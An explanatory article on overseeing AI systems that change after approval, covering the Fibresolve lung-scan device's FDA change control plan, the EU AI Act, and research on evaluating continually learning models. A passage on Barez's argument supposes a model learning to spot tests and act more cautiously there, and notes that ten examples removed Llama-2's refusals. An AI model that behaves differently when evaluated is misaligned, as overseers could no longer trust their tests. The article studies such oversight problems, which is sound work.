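Fibresolve, a program made by Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". Doctors need to distinguish IPF from some 200 other lung diseases because the treatments differ, and this sometimes requires a surgical biopsy. Fibresolve was first authorised in 2024, and the FDA cleared a version with a change control plan on 7 November 2025, 24 days after receiving the application (FDA, 2025).

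The plan permits a new model design, new training data, and extra inputs such as age, sex and lung function. The main risk of each change is that the program becomes less accurate or works less well on new kinds of patients. To guard against this, Imvaria must compare each new version with the previous one, using the same statistical standards as in the original application, and show that it is "non-inferior", though not necessarily better.

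*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Imvaria used the plan. Version 2 adds a neural network that combines the scan with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. If the lung measurement is missing, the program uses version 1. The study ran both versions on data from the same 300 patients.

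| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF whom it flagged (sensitivity) | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without IPF whom it didn't flag (specificity) | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

On the thin-slice scans Fibresolve is intended for, version 2 flagged one more of the 40 patients with IPF and wrongly flagged two fewer of the 97 others. Differences this small could be chance. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases, so the extra inputs didn't help detect the early disease that is hardest to see.

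Version 2 passed because the plan required only that sensitivity not fall by more than ten points. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, well above the limit of −10.

A ten-point margin could allow a gradual decline if the maker compared each new version only with the previous one. Suppose each update lowered sensitivity by three points, with an uncertainty of about five points either way. The interval would reach down to −8, so every update would pass, and after four updates sensitivity would have fallen from 41% to 29%. Even the second update would probably fail if it were compared with the original device, as FDA recommends. Fibresolve's public summary mentions only the comparison with the previous version, but the original standards also apply, which Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues give as a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The sensitivity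 standard would stop the decline before it reached 29%.

A bigger weakness is that the study used the 300 patients whose scans FDA had considered possibly too old. Testing both versions on the same people makes the comparison fair, but the study can't show whether either version works well on today's scanners. Keeping up with scanner changes is a main reason to update a model. Imvaria's chief executive also co-wrote the study.

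### Few plans, and no known device that trains itself

Few makers have followed Imvaria. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers call this a missed opportunity and couldn't identify what holds makers back. This may be partly because a plan helps only a maker that already knows what it will want to change.

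The FDA's full list has grown to 1,614 AI devices, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). As of September 2026, none of them used generative AI or a large language model.

A plan could in principle let a device update its own weights in use, because the guidance covers changes that software makes automatically ("continuous learning"). FDA staff said in the webinar that such changes are more complex to review. They suggested that makers set boundaries for them and urged makers to discuss them with the agency before applying. In 2019 FDA described the AI devices it had authorised as generally "locked", meaning that they didn't learn in use, and it doesn't appear to have named an exception since. One may still exist, because the published count doesn't separate automatic plans from manual ones.

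Even with permission to keep learning after approval, a device like Fibresolve would have little to learn from. ByteDance's recommender receives data within minutes on whether a user clicked. In the Fibresolve test, specialists reached the correct diagnosis through discussion. They had tissue from surgery for 94.7% of the patients and could also see how the illness had developed. A hospital could get faster feedback by recording whether doctors agreed with the program, but the program would then learn to agree with them even when they were wrong.

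### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception. The Act classes AI medical devices as high-risk if EU law requires an outside assessment of them. The maker must have the system assessed again after a "substantial modification", a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's purpose or its compliance with the Act. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change doesn't count as substantial if the maker specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

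The Act also requires makers of such systems to limit feedback loops, in which biased output influences what the system learns next. For example, a program might miss IPF more often in women than in men, and doctors who trusted it might then record other diagnoses for those women. If the program learned from those records, its mistakes would appear to be correct.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. The Act's concept of a substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device law, which continues to apply. A change that is acceptable under one law may therefore still need review under the other. The FDA's guidance is more practical for makers because it includes sample plans and detailed questions about the protocol.

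The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. On either timetable, the high-risk rules don't yet apply to medical devices.

### Whether a test result expires

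In January 2026 Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that an evaluation of a model is no longer valid once the model learns in use. He imagines a coding assistant that learns from security researchers and becomes better at attacking software, so an earlier finding that it had little such ability is no longer true. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of a test and behave more cautiously there than with ordinary users. There is no new release to show when the old results stopped being valid, and after an accident it would be hard to tell whether the original training or the later learning caused it.

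Barez suggests four remedies, none of them fully developed:

- Regulators could limit how far a model may drift from the tested version and require new tests if it goes further. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. Ten training examples were enough to stop Llama-2 from refusing harmful requests, so a small amount of training can change behaviour a great deal.
- Developers could log what the model learns from use. This would help investigators find the cause of a failure, but only after the failure.
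- Developers could keep the parts responsible for safe behaviour fixed and let only other parts learn. An adapter already leaves the main weights alone, but the model adds the adapter's output to theirs, so the new part can still override the old one.
- Regulators could test the model continuously instead of once. Cursor does something like this itself with automatic tests on each checkpoint. Barez's worry is that a model that learns from everything would also learn from the tests.

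The last problem can be solved fairly simply by switching off learning in a copy of the model and testing the copy. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, includes this in a broader proposal. Barez co-wrote the paper, but it weakens the contrast he had drawn. He had written that the evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the next version. The paper points out that systems with fixed weights also change as conversations grow longer and as they store notes for later.

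Approval of an agent should cover more than its weights, because its instructions and notes can also change what it does. An edited instruction changed Grok's behaviour within hours. Claude Sonnet 5 solved nearly twice as many of the simulated bank's tasks once it had collected notes, so a test without notes would have badly underestimated what it could do later.

But an operator can delete the notes and get back exactly the system that was tested. The objection also hardly applies to Fibresolve, which has no conversations or notes and gives one of two answers for each scan. Fixed weights guarantee nearly fixed behaviour in such a device, so regulators have more reason to rely on them than they do with a chatbot.

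The same difference affects how much testing is possible. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing a system after every change ideal, but infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user. A maker of lung-scan software could test every new version overnight on the same few hundred scans, but no comparable set of questions covers everything people ask a chatbot.

For general-purpose systems, the paper proposes letting copies learn from simulated users for a long time, pausing at intervals to test them. The results would train a monitor that predicts how a system in real use will change. The paper acknowledges that this may not work, because tiny early differences might grow until prediction becomes impossible, as with the weather, or because the simulated users might never push the system into a harmful pattern that real ones would. It doesn't report a trial of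 the approach.

Learning in use also makes it harder to decide who is responsible. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually makes it discriminate again. The agent caused the change but is the least able to notice it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model. A change control plan avoids much of this problem because the maker has to define and test the changes. The manufacturer is also responsible for the remedy in a vehicle recall.

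### New knowledge inside an unchanged file

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) aims to preserve some of an approval's value when a model learns. The paper notes that test reports and certificates refer to one exact file, and that every usual way of adding knowledge to the weights produces a different file. Its method changes the weights in use but keeps the released file recoverable bit for bit.

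It works with models whose developer has rounded each weight to a 4-bit code to save memory. A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values, so each one stands for a range of numbers, which the paper calls a cell. If the available values include 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, everything between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2. If training then moves a weight from 0.2 to 0.23, rounding it again gives 0.2, the same as in the released file. But the model in use now computes 2.3 instead of 2.0 for an input of 10.

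To keep each weight in its cell, the method computes

weight in use = released weight + M × tanh(s × BA)

B and A are thin matrices like those of a LoRA adapter, and s is a constant. The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the weight cannot move by more than M, which is small enough to keep the weight inside the cell. The additions are stored in a separate file, and subtracting them restores the original model.

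This method stored 83% to 99% of a set of real facts in published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models. Learning several sets in a row was harder. In a model with eight billion weights that kept rehearsing old material, each earlier set still had at least 92.8% of its original score at the end. But the score on newly learned material fell by roughly half over six sets because the cells were filling up. The operator can make room by rounding the changed weights and saving them to a new file, but that file is a new release.

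The main limitation is that the model's behaviour can change even when its file doesn't. Liu and colleagues state that the original tests don't carry over to the updated model. Over one series of updates, its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points. In another case, they forced the weights from a failed training run back into their cells, so that every weight would still have rounded to its released value, but the model predicted text as badly as if it were guessing among two million equally likely tokens. This is also evidence against relying on limits on how far weights can drift, since the model was useless even though its weights stayed within the limit.

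An ordinary adapter kept in a separate file also leaves the release unchanged, and anyone can remove it. The cells add a limit on how far each weight can move. This limit reduced the damage to unrelated abilities in all sixteen comparisons where training had gone normally. The experiments mostly taught the models facts, so it is still unclear whether the method can safely change how a model behaves. A medical device maker that used the method would still have to test each update, but could return to the approved version immediately if a test failed.
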